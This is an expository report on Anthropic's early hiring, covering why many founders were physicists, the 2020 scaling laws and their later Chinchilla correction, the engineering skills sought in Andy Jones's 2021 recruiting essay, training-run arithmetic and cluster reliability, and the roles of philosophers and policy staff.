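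"Community" is also a looser word than "profession". Someone working as a programmer or a physicist could have read about AI safety for years, gone to meetings and made friends in the field. Nolan may well be right in that sense, and a list of former employers would not show it. Bai, for example, came from a physics department, but he could have read about AI safety in his spare time. The same problem affects her claim about effective altruism, which has no membership list. Some supporters sign a public pledge or work for one of its organisations, and others do neither.

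Anthropic's leaders have since played down the connection in public, and people in the movement have criticised them for it. The company's statement to Nolan, as she quotes it, is about combining safety with commercial success and does not mention the movement. There is reason to be cautious about both sides' accounts. Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction made the association embarrassing for any company, and critics who feel Anthropic has abandoned its early ideals have a motive to stress how close it once was to the movement.

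Other accounts published around the stock-market listing describe a similar culture at a later date. *Machine Gods*, a public radio programme, in its summary of Roose and Newton (2026), describes fewer than 200 workers in a cramped office who were obsessed with AI safety and treated business as an afterthought. At nearly 200 people, the company was about five times as large as when it raised money in April 2022. Vendrov, who joined between those two points, recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and adding that all the co-founders had done so. The request resembles the movement's public giving pledges, but it came after the first year, and it shows what the company asked of a new employee rather than what he already believed.

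## Why were so many of the researchers physicists?

At least five of the 32 people who wrote Anthropic's early papers were physicists, and three of the five were founders. Four of them had already worked together on scaling laws at OpenAI, so Anthropic had most of its known physicists from the start. Dario Amodei later said the company also hired physicists on purpose, because he thought talented newcomers could often outperform specialists in a field as young as AI.

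### Who had trained in physics

Jared Kaplan had the longest career in physics. He studied physics and mathematics at Stanford and earned a doctorate at Harvard in 2009, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. His thesis was on holography, the idea that a theory of gravity in a region of space can be equivalent to a theory without gravity on the region's boundary. He spent the first 15 years of his career as an academic theoretical physicist, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*.

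Amodei left physics earlier, after studying it as an undergraduate. He told the investor Anjney Midha in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) that he chose neuroscience because the brain was the closest thing to an intelligence he could study. After his doctorate in biophysics, he held a research post at Stanford's medical school, according to his website. In late 2014 he joined the Chinese technology company Baidu to work on speech recognition.

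Sam McCandlish also had a physics doctorate, Tom Henighan was a physicist, and Yuntao Bai had been a postdoctoral researcher in theoretical high-energy physics. That makes at least five physicists. Anthropic's papers don't describe the training of Sheer El-Showk, Stanislav Fort or Shauna Kravec. If all three were physicists, the total would be eight, a quarter of the authors.

Midha counted four physicists among the first seven co-founders. Only three of the seven named in the prospectus were physicists according to their published biographies, so he may have included an early colleague such as Henighan.

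### Predicting a large model from small ones

The best example of what the physicists contributed is the scaling law of January 2020. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that, with plenty of data and training time, the loss followed a simple formula:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.076, \quad N_c \approx 8.8\times10^{13}.$$

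Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The constant $N_c$ depends on details such as the model's vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The important number is $\alpha$. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or about 0.84, a fall of 16 per cent. Doubling its size lowers the loss by only 5 per cent.

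The table applies the formula to five sizes. The last column converts the loss into the probability the model typically gives the correct next token.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 1 in 56 |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 1 in 29 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 1 in 17 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 1 in 7 |

Because the formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes, a team can find $\alpha$ from small models. Suppose it trains one model with a million parameters and another with 100 million, and measures losses of 4.02 and 2.83. Then $\alpha$ is $\ln(4.02/2.83)/\ln(100)$, or 0.076. Extending the line by another factor of 100 gives a predicted loss of 1.99 for a model with 10 billion parameters. On the same amount of text, training the 100-million-parameter model takes about a hundredth as much compute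 as training the 10-billion-parameter one. In practice a team would train many more than two models, because the loss varies a little from run to run.

The models in the 2020 study ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. GPT-3, with 175 billion, was more than a hundred times larger than the biggest. According to the formula, that increase would lower the loss by about 30 per cent, from 2.30 to 1.60. OpenAI could then judge whether the improvement was worth the cost before training the model.

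### Habits from physics

Physicists often begin by working out which details they can ignore. Kaplan and colleagues varied the depth and width of their models while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and the loss hardly changed. A wide model with six layers had a loss within 3 per cent of that of a narrower model with 48. They could therefore describe performance with three quantities: model size, amount of data and computing power.

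They also worked out the form of an equation before fitting it. To combine model size with the number of training tokens, $D$, they proposed

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}.$$

With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the equation becomes the law for model size, while an unlimited model gives a similar law for data. They also required that changing the vocabulary should only rescale the loss, as a change of units rescales a length. They called a third requirement, about how the loss behaves when data is very plentiful, more speculative.

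*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compares its results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Jared Kaplan and his co-authors hoped that somebody would find the "statistical mechanics" behind their "thermodynamics", meaning a theory of why the laws hold. Kaplan still argued like a physicist in his 2025 talk *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*. According to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Jared Kaplan*, he said that a trend which holds over many orders of magnitude will probably continue for a long time.

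Amodei said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that a model's loss was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, "which you don't see outside of physics", although specific abilities were much harder to forecast.

Dario Amodei also drew on physics to guess why the scaling laws exist. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, he compared language to the electrical noise in a resistor, whose large and small fluctuations occur in a regular proportion. He suggested that language likewise has a few very common patterns and many rarer ones, and that a larger model might learn more of the rare ones. He called this "pure speculation".

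A later experiment suggests that the guess is incomplete at best. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on random walks through a randomly connected network of points. This data had no long tail of rare patterns, yet the loss still followed a power law. Amodei's long tail may still help to explain the scaling laws for language.

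### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice on how to divide a fixed amount of computing power, $C$, between a larger model and more text. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget a larger model means less text. They concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of text as $C^{0.27}$. By this rule, a team with a thousand times more computing power should make its model about 155 times larger but use only six or seven times more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says this conclusion led to the development of large models such as GPT-3.

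The advice turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division in three ways, and each time found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, roughly as $C^{0.5}$, so that with a thousand times more computing power, both should increase about 32-fold.

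To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on more than four times as much text. It outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. At Chinchilla's ratio, the computing power used for GPT-3 would have been enough to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

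The new estimate also needed a small correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) partly reconstructed DeepMind's data and refitted one of its three estimates. This raised the exponent for model size from 0.46 to 0.51, closer to the other two estimates, and strengthened the main conclusion.

In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that if data grew as slowly as they advised, models would eventually run short of it, and the loss could not keep falling as fast as they predicted. They expected this conflict at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance there. In hindsight, the conflict more likely came from their faulty advice about data.

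### What had gone wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same long schedule in every run, even when they were interested in the results of much shorter training.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues checked this with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 method, then made changes to it one after another. The table gives their exponents for model size on one of two datasets. The starting value is comparable to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text in each training step), which brought their value to 0.73.

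| Training method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and other settings to each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference. The warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, mattered more. It was so long that small models needed extra text to get through it. This made them seem to need more data than they did, and made the best model size seem to grow too quickly.

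Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the error to the missing embeddings. They estimated the total number of parameters as

$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}.$$

A model with a million parameters outside the embeddings has about 5.7 million in total, so the 2020 method left out more than four-fifths of them. For a model with a billion, it left out less than 5 per cent. Between the two models, the count without embeddings grows a thousandfold, but the total grows only about 180-fold. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models to check. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

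Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters out of their count of model size because models of different depths then fell on a single line, while the full count obscured the trend. A physicist's preference for the simplest description had helped them find the scaling law for loss, but it also contributed to the error in their advice on how much data to use.

Their straight lines also left out the loss's floor, $E$, which exists because even a perfect model could not predict every word. A better formula is $L = E + AN^{-\alpha}$, which curves on a log-log plot. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, leaving out the floor can easily make the exponent appear less than half its true size. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must eventually level off but saw no sign of it in their data.

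### Does the error count against hiring physicists?

The mistake in the 2020 paper counts a little against the physicists. Choosing warm-up, batch size and optimiser settings is part of the craft of machine learning, and experienced specialists might have been more likely to question the choices. But the paper's ten authors included machine-learning specialists such as Alec Radford, and none of them prevented the mistake. DeepMind's researchers corrected the paper's advice but guessed wrongly about what had caused the error.

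The loss in efficiency was moderate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated that by 2023 the corrected division was worth about 3.7 times as much computing power, compared with about 350 times for replacing an older type of network with transformers. They assumed that developers had followed the 2020 advice, which is uncertain for many models.

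The central finding, that loss falls predictably as models grow, held up. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the physicists using much the same method, but with better experiments. They too trained smaller models, fitted power laws and extrapolated to a larger one. By 2023 Amodei was explaining to Midha the corrected rule that, with $n$ times more computing power, data and model size should each increase by a factor of the square root of $n$.

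The correction also came too late to affect Anthropic's early hiring, because nearly all of the 32 authors had joined by the time it appeared in March 2022. In 2021 the founders could point to GPT-3 as a successful prediction and had no strong reason to doubt the advice on data.

### Skill, acquaintance or overlooked talent

If physics skills transferred especially well, physicists should have been most useful in work that involved measuring and fitting. The scaling laws work is consistent with this explanation. Their roles at Anthropic match it imperfectly, since Kaplan and Bai mainly did experiments and McCandlish worked on pretraining, but Henighan mostly built infrastructure.

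Amodei's account weakens the case for specialised skill. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his contribution to scaling had been to ask what would happen if a network were larger, and then to "plot some graphs." He said this was not doctoral-level experimental design and that anyone could have done it if told it was important. He thought the most valuable quality in a researcher was open-mindedness, which often comes from being new to a field. That would favour able newcomers from many subjects.

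Another possibility is that physicists recruited people they knew. If so, many of the physicists should have worked together before, as some of the founders had. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei published a paper together on training with large batches in December 2018, before Kaplan started at OpenAI. Kaplan and Amodei had also both held Hertz Fellowships as graduate students, though they may not have met that way. Personal connections explain less about physicists' wider movement into AI. For example, Dan Roberts, a theoretical physicist featured in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, joined OpenAI years after Anthropic's founders had left.

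Physicists may also have been an overlooked source of talent, which was Amodei's main explanation when Midha asked him. In biology, he said, people need years of knowledge before they can do important work, but AI was young and changing so fast that long experience could even be a disadvantage. Physics offered "a lot of raw talent" without much experience in AI, and the company had thought of hiring physicists because several founders were physicists themselves.

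Midha remembered that in the company's early days, Amodei believed that enough physicists and a few infrastructure engineers could outdo larger and richer teams. The idea would have appealed to a start-up competing with Google for staff. Neither man said that physicists accepted lower pay, so it is unclear whether they were cheap to hire as well as easy to find.

By late 2024, Anthropic had nearly a thousand employees and was hiring senior people from rival companies. Amodei said it was still hiring physicists as well, because theoretical physicists "can learn things really fast". This suggests that Anthropic had not hired physicists earlier merely as a substitute for experienced researchers it could not attract.

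Prior acquaintance best explains why so many of the founders were physicists, while the policy Amodei described makes most sense as a way to hire overlooked talent. The evidence on later hires is thinner, because Bai is the only one of the five known physicists who came from outside OpenAI. Amodei told Midha that the company had statistics showing hiring physicists worked, but he gave no figures. A fair test would compare physicists with people from other subjects who had passed the same interviews.

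## What did the company want from engineers?

Anthropic wanted exceptionally good programmers and did not require them to know machine learning. A shortage of such people was limiting its safety research, according to *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021). The company needed them partly to train large models. Its biggest model of 2021 would have taken about 32 years to train on a single chip, so engineers had to make hundreds of chips work together to finish in weeks.

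### The recruiting essay

Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published the essay on 23 November 2021 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI safety. He wrote that the company would also have liked more researchers and operations staff, but that engineers were the bottleneck. Several other safety organisations had told him the same.

Jones's explanation began with GPT-3. Before OpenAI released it in 2020, people in AI safety could mostly only predict what might go wrong with powerful systems. GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems that worried them, but it might already have some of the same faults, so people in the field could start running experiments. Those experiments needed a lot of custom software. Jones put the projects at hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage programs that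 big.

The change was less sudden than he made it sound. In 2018, Catherine Olsson wrote in 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* that some safety teams wanted a growing number of engineers. OpenAI's safety team advertised for a software engineer around the same time. But the software got much bigger after GPT-3.

Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's lead systems architect, agreed with Jones in 80,000 Hours' interview *Nova DasSarma information security and AI systems*, recorded on 31 March 2022. She said many machine-learning experiments were simple ideas but took "pretty ridiculous engineering efforts" to run. She and Jones were both recruiting, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But she also said the company could take on another four or five experienced people to do her kind of work without slowing down, a large gap for a company of about 35.

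Jones gave two firm requirements, based on the engineers Anthropic already had. All of them had been great software engineers before they moved into AI safety, and all of them were easy to get on with. He then listed traits that were common among them:

- experience with distributed systems, in which many computers share a task
- experience with numerical software
- concern about AI safety, and a habit of thinking about it
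- the ability to read current machine-learning papers comfortably
- expertise in something hard to find, such as security, infrastructure, data, numerical methods or social science

Several of the engineers had only one of the optional traits or none. Experience training neural networks is not on the list. More surprisingly, concern about safety is only optional, although Jones opened the essay by asking for "aligned" engineers, meaning people who shared the company's aims.

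### Could you fix PyTorch?

Jones said that anyone who could add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work should apply. So should anyone who could reach that level in a month or two. His example was PyTorch, a library many researchers use to build and train neural networks.

Jones liked the test because it was close to what he and his colleagues did all day. In his message to Women in Machine Learning, he even said that all of Anthropic's research "reduces to" this kind of work. That exaggerates, since somebody also has to decide which experiments are worth running. But the test suits a company whose staff share a large body of code, because a contributor has to find the right lines in a program that thousands of strangers wrote, change them without breaking anything else, and persuade a reviewer to accept the change.

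In 2017, Dario Amodei had suggested that OpenAI applicants code a model from a recent paper, which tested whether they could make a network learn. Jones proposed an exercise that tested the ability to work on big software with other people, and a good programmer could pass it with much less knowledge of machine learning.

One reader complained that "great" was too vague to help anyone judge themselves. Jones replied that he and several other engineers had tried seriously to define great software engineering, but felt they had focused on details and missed the larger point. They were looking for skills they found hard to specify, and the test was the best description they had. Another reader pointed out that a programmer must already know the library and its weaknesses to think of a worthwhile change. The test therefore measures familiarity as well as ability, and someone who has never used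 PyTorch could fail it for lack of knowledge they would gain in a month on the job.

Jones thought the machine learning was quick to pick up. He guessed that someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need a few months of full-time study before it stopped being the main obstacle to a job. DasSarma thought the machine learning was often easier than the software engineering. She recommended machine learning notes that Jared Kaplan had written for physicists, and encouraged strong engineers who found them readable to apply.

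### Engineers who did research

Jones wrote that Anthropic had no hard distinction between researchers and engineers. He thought many engineers imagined an older arrangement, in which researchers build an interesting prototype and hand it to engineers to tidy up. To avoid that role, they applied for research posts and did badly, because interviewers judged them on their weaker skills. At Anthropic even a prototype needed serious engineering, so engineers were involved from the start.

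Jones gave four examples. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, were engineers. Some of the "most pure engineers" at Anthropic spent weeks studying learning curves, which show how a model's loss falls during training, and testing changes to the network's design. One of the purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs on different computers call one another. The new hire who had most excited his colleagues was an engineer who built computer clusters for academics as a hobby. He did not name this person, but the description fits DasSarma, who co-founded Hofvarpnir Studios, a nonprofit that runs a cluster for university safety researchers.

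The company's papers partly support him. Nelson Elhage, who came from software engineering, was the first author of the paper on transformer circuits within the company's first year. But the papers credit research and infrastructure contributors separately. Although people could move between the two kinds of work, most evidently spent more time on one than the other.

Anthropic still gives applicants much the same advice. On its late 2026 careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company tells people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews. It adds that engineers are authors on all its papers, often first authors.

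### The arithmetic of a training run

Anthropic's largest model in 2021 had 52 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 400 billion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, the training took

$$6 \times (52\times10^{9}) \times (400\times10^{9}) \approx 1.25\times10^{23}$$

arithmetic operations. To turn that into time, suppose that the company used Nvidia's A100, a common training chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second (312 teraflops). Suppose too that the chips averaged 40 per cent of their peak and that there were 512 of them. The choice of chip, the percentage and the size of the cluster are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

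Each chip would then do about 125 trillion useful operations per second, and the whole run would take a billion chip-seconds, or about 11,600 chip-days. With 512 chips, it would take 23 days. DasSarma gave a price of roughly $24,000 for an A100, so the chips would cost about $12 million, a tenth of Anthropic's first funding round, excluding the network and electricity.

The time depends heavily on how busy the engineers can keep the chips:

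| Share of peak speed | Days on 512 chips |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 45 |
| 30 per cent | 30 |
| 40 per cent | 23 |
| 50 per cent | 18 |

Every row of the table assumes the same model and data. A team that uses 40 per cent of its chips' capacity can train two such models in the time a team using 20 per cent needs for one. Chris Olah expected a good engineer to improve efficiency by at least a tenth. Going from 40 to 44 per cent would save about two days on this run and on every later run of the same size.

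### What it takes to keep the run going

The model is too big for one chip. In a common training method, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes of memory, which hold its value, the latest correction to it, and running averages that help set the size of the next step. The model's 52 billion parameters therefore need about 830 gigabytes, and an A100 has at most 80. Engineers have to split every copy of the model across at least 11 chips, and in practice more, because the intermediate results also need memory. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so one slow connection leaves chips that cost thousands of dollars each idle. DasSarma said she aimed to minimise slack and keep the most expensive part of the system running as much of the time as possible.

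Hardware also breaks. If a chip, or something it depends on, failed once in every 1,000 days of use, a run of 11,600 chip-days would have about 12 failures, or one every two days. Without special software, each failure would stop the whole run. The chance of finishing without a failure would be about one in 100,000.

Engineers deal with this by saving the state of the model at intervals. When something fails, the software has to detect it, move the work to a spare machine and restart from the last save. On average, each failure loses half the time between saves, so 12 failures would waste about six days with daily saves, or about six hours with hourly ones. But each save is hundreds of gigabytes, so the engineers also have to find a way to write it without holding up the training.

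Most experiments are much smaller than this, and they compete for the same machines. DasSarma gave the example of a laboratory that gives every researcher one chip. Researchers use their chips only some of the time, but when they do, they often want to run several versions of an experiment. Eight one-day versions take eight days on one chip. If the laboratory pools its chips and writes software to share them, the researcher can borrow seven idle ones and finish in a day. She thought a well-designed cluster could be more than twice as efficient as a bad one.

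The hardest decision, made before each kind of experiment, was how big a computer the company needed. Different parts of the hardware and software start to fail at different scales. DasSarma called this decision probably the biggest concern in her job, because so much money depended on it.

The job also included security. A trained model costs millions of dollars, but a thief could carry it away on a small disk. DasSarma ran the cluster and was responsible for protecting the model files. Her suggestions included limiting who could open them and raising an alarm when someone tried from an unexpected city. She also worried about code written by models, which researchers have to run to test how well a model programs. She thought common industry practice did too little to isolate this code from the rest of the system. Jones built Anthropic's sandbox, the software that isolates such code.

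Much of this work continues. A more recent Anthropic job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*, lists improving the cluster's throughput and its reliability for big jobs among a research engineer's tasks.

### Four early engineers

Elhage came from systems software. He worked at Ksplice, whose product updates the core of the Linux operating system without a restart, and then at Oracle after it bought the company. At Stripe, where Daniela Amodei also worked, he helped start Sorbet, a tool that finds errors in programs before they run. He also researched the security of software that lets one computer behave like several, and presented the work at the Black Hat conference in 2011. None of the earlier jobs he lists was in machine learning. At Anthropic he worked first on interpretability and later on pretraining.

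DasSarma studied information systems and classics at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. She ran computers for university research teams and for the National Center for Biotechnology Information, a US government institute, then worked as a data engineer at technology companies, including several start-ups. She had used machine learning but had not done research on it. In her spare time she had built a program that watched online chat groups for conversations turning heated and alerted a moderator. She said that Anthropic's researchers had a deep understanding of machine learning that she often lacked. She came to the company through a friend who knew that "Andy", presumably Jones, was looking for help with infrastructure.

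Zac Hatfield-Dodds specialised in testing software. PyCon's *Zac Hatfield-Dodds*, his speaker biography for the Python conference, mentions his doctoral research at the Australian National University and his work on Hypothesis, a free testing tool. A programmer using Hypothesis states a rule that should always hold, for example that a sorted list contains the same items as the original, and the tool generates many inputs to try to break it. This is useful in machine learning, where a bug may make the model learn a little worse without crashing the program. Hatfield-Dodds lists learning, testing and verification as his doctoral subjects, so he had some contact with machine learning. But in the bibliography *Zac Hatfield-Dodds*, the papers from 2019 and 2020 are about testing, and the first on language models is Anthropic's paper of December 2021. By 2023 he led the company's assurance team,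 according to Software Engineering Radio's *Zac Hatfield-Dodds on Property-Based Testing in Python* (2023).

Jones had the most experience of machine learning. He had been a machine-learning researcher and a quantitative trader, using mathematical models to trade. Around 2014 he used neural networks to analyse images from DNA tests. Later, working independently, he wrote a guide to debugging reinforcement learning programs and studied scaling laws in board games, testing whether the performance of small systems on small games could predict that of large systems on large ones. The scaling work was close to the founders' own research.

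One of the four had been a machine-learning researcher, two had some contact with the field, and the fourth lists none. All four have written or spoken about their careers, and they may not be typical of the ten authors who mainly worked on infrastructure. But Jones found something similar when he surveyed the backgrounds of 24 technical staff, probably in late 2021 or early 2022 given the company's size. None had a doctorate in machine learning, though Anthropic had hired two people who did by the time he reported the result. A doctorate is a narrow measure, since Olah and Brown knew the field well without one. Using a broader measure, Anthropic says that about half of its technical staff in late 2026 had no previous experience of machine learning.

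### Job titles, offices and visas

In 2021 Anthropic advertised for security, infrastructure and research engineers, among others. Jones said the company used these titles because the people it liked used them to describe themselves. It mostly wanted good general engineers, ideally with deep knowledge of one subject in which the company lacked expertise.

By March 2022 the main openings were in data engineering, infrastructure and security. Data engineers would turn large amounts of messy text into usable training data. For infrastructure, DasSarma wanted strong software engineers, preferably with experience of graphics processors and Kubernetes, which she said was hard to get elsewhere. For security, she cared less about candidates' backgrounds than about whether they habitually looked for ways around a barrier.

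The company was stricter about location than about any of the optional skills. When a reader asked about remote work, Jones said that people had to work in person and that the company would say so in its job advertisements in the new year. In another reply, he said staff had to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco. This reply seems to be the later one, so the company had probably relaxed the rule or begun to make exceptions. He admitted that the policy lost the company some talent, but thought the benefit to its culture was worth it so far.

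Anthropic sponsored visas. Jones urged people abroad to apply in time for the annual lottery for the H-1B, an American visa for skilled workers. Entering the lottery was easy, he said, but it was the first step in "a long and difficult process".

### Who could not get in

Many readers wanted to help but felt the essay was not for them. A self-taught programmer who had built websites wrote on LessWrong that they had spent four frustrating years trying to get into machine learning or AI safety. They felt that people in the field kept saying there was an emergency but made it clear that only a "99th percentile programmer" who could live near San Francisco could help. An experienced engineer could work only part time and remotely because they had a child at home. Another reader said Anthropic had turned them down for a research position five minutes earlier.

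Many people were interested in the field. Redwood Research, one of the other organisations Jones recommended, had recently received about 500 applications for a machine-learning course with 30 places, and said it had turned away many people who seemed very promising. So the companies were short of people who met their standard and could move to where the jobs were.

Jones was asked why safety groups were short of engineers when their meetings were full of programmers. He said that some of the programmers did not know about the jobs, some had the wrong experience, and Anthropic wanted "very, very good software engineers". He had meant to publish a companion guide for people who could not yet pass his test, but found it much harder to write than he expected. In the meantime he recommended a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, but readers said it was for people who had never programmed.

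The high standard made some sense for a company of about 30 people, where a weak engineer could break a cluster that everyone else depended on and few colleagues had time to teach. It fit less well with the essay's broader claim that AI safety as a whole needed engineers, because someone would need to train them and Anthropic was not offering to. Outside the company, Hofvarpnir was trying to hire one junior engineer whom DasSarma could train.

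### Asking for opinions about the future

Besides the library test, Jones asked engineers he met for their thoughts on AI and the future. To pass, they had to give a nuanced and well-considered answer.

One reader thought this was a very bad interview question because it rewards speaking well, which has little to do with programming. The reader argued that competition for staff makes the problem worse, because richer technology companies test programming skill carefully and reject applicants who talk better than they code. Those people then apply elsewhere, so a small company will meet an unusual number of them. Applicants could also rehearse their answers now that Jones had published the question.

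Jones replied that it was a test for engineers to apply to themselves, and "that's as far as it goes". He declined to discuss the real interviews, joking that the reader had explained very well why he shouldn't. His answer addresses the worst case, in which a fluent speaker gets a job without being able to code, but it doesn't quite match the essay, in which he says he asks people he meets the question. A friendly engineer's first impression can affect who applies.

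Anthropic did not require engineers to share its views on the alignment problem. When someone asked whether the company would want a great engineer who was sceptical about it, the answer was "Yes!", with the warning that such an engineer might not want to work there.

### Whether better engineering makes AI safer

Another reader asked why anyone should expect Anthropic's work to reduce risk overall, when people were still arguing about whether OpenAI had increased it. Someone else replied that it depended on how much one valued research such as interpretability, compared with any harm from slightly speeding up the race between companies. The two then disagreed about the word "plausible". Jones did not take part.

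DasSarma answered the question a few months later. She accepted that her work might advance AI's abilities more than its safety. But she said that if safety-minded people refused to work anywhere that built powerful models, only those who wanted to go as fast as possible would be left. She argued that stopping the research in the United States would drive out safety researchers while the research continued elsewhere. Even if large language models could never be made safe, she thought her work would at worst reduce the harm by giving other researchers more time to find a different design. She also pointed out that researchers had discovered induction heads while trying to understand models, rather than to make them more capable.

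Concern about who would be left is a reasonable argument for having careful people inside these companies, but it is less clear how building better clusters gives anyone more time. Induction heads are also a weak example, because Elhage and his colleagues first described them in tiny models that need very little computing power.

The objection also applies more strongly to engineers than to most of Anthropic's other staff. Software that doubles the useful work of 512 chips halves the training time of any model, safe or not, whereas an interpretability researcher's findings are mainly useful for understanding models. If safety research can be done without large models, most of the engineering Jones was recruiting for is unjustified.

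## Which other disciplines were hired, and which were missing?

Anthropic's early staff included at least two philosophers, a neuroscientist and a small policy group, who did much of the work that depended on people's judgments. Nobody named in the early papers worked mainly on theoretical alignment, product or sales. The company had nothing to sell, so the lack of salespeople is unsurprising. The absence of theorists fits an argument about research that Amanda Askell and her co-authors made in the company's first paper.

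### Philosophers

Askell has a doctorate in philosophy from New York University. Her thesis was on infinite ethics, the problem of comparing outcomes that contain infinite amounts of good or bad. According to Askell's *About Me*, she also works on decision theory and formal epistemology, the study of how confident a person should be given the evidence. At OpenAI she was a research scientist on the policy team, where she worked on debate and on measuring how well people do at tasks used to test AI.

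At Anthropic she broke the vague word "aligned" into three qualities that researchers could test. A helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for any details it needs. An honest model is accurate and calibrated, so when it claims 80 per cent confidence, it is right 80 per cent of the time. It also doesn't claim abilities it lacks, such as booking a flight. A harmless model refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice.

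Askell and colleagues admitted that these criteria were ambiguous and could conflict, for example when a user wants help hurting someone else. They thought a broad definition made measurement easier because it encouraged testers to try many kinds of challenge. A philosopher's training suits this work, but Catherine Olsson, a software engineer, and Jared Kaplan, a physicist, also did some of it, writing the sample conversations that showed the model how an assistant should behave.

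Jackson Kernion's philosophy background is less obvious from his work. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists him among the philosophy alumni of the University of California, Berkeley, and Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists him among the philosophers at Anthropic. But there is no sign that Anthropic hired him to do philosophy. In his early jobs there, he helped improve the alignment tests, found and managed the workers who talked to the models, and maintained infrastructure. Ganguli and colleagues list him as a core infrastructure contributor to their February 2022 paper.

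### A neuroscientist from Stanford

Deep Ganguli has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from New York University and a first degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley. He managed science grants at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation. He then directed research programmes at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, according to Stanford HAI's *Deep Ganguli*. He therefore had technical training and experience of bringing different disciplines together.

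Ganguli came to Anthropic through a friend. Field (2025) writes in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* that Jack Clark wanted to hire him to make sure AI "interacts positively with people", in everything from personal relationships to geopolitics. Ganguli had seen the scaling results and saw no sign that progress was slowing. He started the company's societal impacts team and still leads it.

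His work on the first paper was narrower: he measured how often the models wrote toxic text, with help from Andy Jones and others. The team took 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and had each model continue every opening 25 times. A separate program then scored the results for toxicity.

After finishing the sentence, a model sometimes also wrote the user's reply, typically a cheerful thank-you. This extra text lowered the toxicity score by more than the safety methods being tested did. Askell and colleagues stopped the models from writing these replies because they could otherwise have mistaken the added politeness for an improvement in the answer.

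### Policy staff and researchers on one paper

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* is the best early example of policy and technical staff writing together. Clark conceived the first drafts and built the main arguments about why companies develop large models and what governments and developers should do. Ganguli ran the experiments, drew the figures and helped write the main arguments, while Dario Amodei advised on the framing. Liane Lovitt suggested ways to make the paper clearer to policymakers.

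Danny Hernandez compared the computing power available to universities and companies, and Dawn Drain explained how developers use scaling laws. Kaplan wrote the software for the experiments.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" argues that a large model's overall error is predictable but its specific abilities are not. Companies therefore know enough to justify building the model but not enough to foresee what it will do. To illustrate this, Ganguli tested whether language models could predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. He and his co-authors did not think anyone should use a language model for this, but chose it as a clear example of a harmful ability that could appear unintentionally.

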